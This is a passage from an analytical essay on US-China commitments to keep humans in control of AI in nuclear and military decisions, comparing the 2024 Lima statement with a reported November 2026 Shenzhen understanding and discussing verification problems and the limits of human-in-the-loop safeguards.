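There are good reasons not to ban AI from nuclear systems completely. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) weighs AI's benefits and drawbacks across the whole nuclear enterprise and finds it potentially useful for predicting when equipment will need maintenance and for planning operations. A program that predicts when a pump will fail seems unlikely to start a war. The article's first principle is human control, which it applies to nuclear decision-making "processes" and not only to the moment of decision. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward* likewise considers deciding where to use AI, from early-warning data to autonomous targeting, far more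 complex than deciding to keep a person in charge of launching.

The American formula of 2022 allows AI at every stage if people stay involved in the critical actions. It would have given an officer like Petrov some protection, but human involvement can become a formality. An officer with four minutes and a screen showing 98 percent confidence can't recheck the satellite's raw data, and may never have seen the system make a mistake. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) connect the Lima sentence to a document that the United States, Britain and France submitted in 2022. They argue that managing the risks of AI in nuclear command takes more than a person in the loop.

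Checking compliance would be difficult even for the narrow promise. An inspector would have to study China's launch procedures and confirm that no automatic system could bypass the leadership, and no nuclear power lets a rival do this. A software update could also make the findings obsolete a week later. Such a system has gone unnoticed before. The public learned only after the Cold War that the Soviet Union had built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for getting launch orders through if an attack had killed its leaders.

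The narrow promise of human control over nuclear weapons needs little verification, however, because leaders have their own reasons to keep it. Stokes observes that Chinese leaders insist on tight political control of these weapons, which suggests that Xi would be very unlikely to let a machine decide whether to use them.

A ban covering the whole system would lose that advantage, because generals have reasons to want faster and better warning. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as AI, which would be hard because radars have used statistical software to filter out noise for decades. Inspectors would also need access to the sensors, the programs that combine their data and the planning tools. An inspector who learned how a warning system tells missiles from clouds would also learn how to fool it, so a country that fears a surprise attack would have good reason to refuse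 inspections. The talks Allen wanted would provide less certainty than inspections but would require each side to reveal less.

### Whether the promise was too easy

A year before the Lima meeting, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called a deal on human control of nuclear weapons "low-hanging fruit." He told Breaking Defense that nobody wants AI to control nuclear weapons and that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree." If he was right, the 2024 statement ruled out something neither president intended to do.

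Sullivan conceded much of this. He told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. His concern was the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces." He saw a simple principle as a starting point that could lead to further steps. He cautioned that those steps might never come, since that was up to China, and that he had no assurances from the incoming Trump administration either.

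The history of the sentence supports Sullivan on one point. A promise without consequences should not take two years to obtain, and China had put off this one for months before Lima, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The United States had dropped the nuclear passage from its own declaration because it might have deterred other countries from signing. Beijing evidently saw some disadvantage in discussing nuclear weapons with Washington at all, but accepted it in Lima.

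Xi's personal endorsement also avoids one of Allen's objections to Chinese diplomacy, that the foreign ministry can't speak for the PLA, because Xi commands the PLA. Still, the statement gave the Americans none of the information about the PLA's software that Allen had wanted.

Sullivan's defense is weaker on what came next, because he presented the sentence as a foundation and nobody visibly built on it for two years. The month before Lima, the Biden administration had issued a national security memorandum barring the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures, as GZERO Media noted. No public Chinese equivalent followed, and the official AI talks lapsed until September 2026.

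### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Bessent relayed the next presidential statement on military AI in a CNBC interview the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He said both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes." He added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions," and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." AsiaOne also mentioned "other safeguards" without describing any.

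One of these versions covers any military decision, while the others cover only major actions, and Bessent did not say what counts as major. A strike on an airfield presumably does, but a drone selecting a single truck as its target may not, even though autonomous weapons of that kind are much closer to ordinary use than an AI with nuclear launch authority.

Bessent's wording is broader than the Lima statement because it extends to conventional war, where Wang had expected agreement to get "a little murkier." It is also weaker, because the presidents in Lima spoke of human control over a decision, while in Bessent's account the machine makes the decision and a human is "involved." That could mean little more than approving a list of targets. The AsiaOne report includes nothing he said specifically about nuclear weapons, and a leader who acted on a false warning would satisfy both understandings.

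China has not clearly confirmed the joint commitment Bessent described. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government's website carried on the day of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." That wording is stronger than Bessent's "involved," but it describes what the countries should do and does not mention military decisions. Trump's reported reply covers the general relationship and Taiwan. Xinhua does report one agreement, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, so it did not omit agreements as a rule. Bessent may have turned a remark by Xi into a joint commitment, or Xi may have agreed to something that Beijing preferred not to publish.

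Ten days before the interview, Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology," according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was referring to AI in general, not nuclear weapons specifically. The same report says Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

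*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement appeared as the same sentence in two official readouts, but the accounts of Shenzhen, an American interview and a Chinese paragraph, only partly overlap. Treasury Secretary Bessent did not say whether the Pentagon or the PLA would have to change anything.
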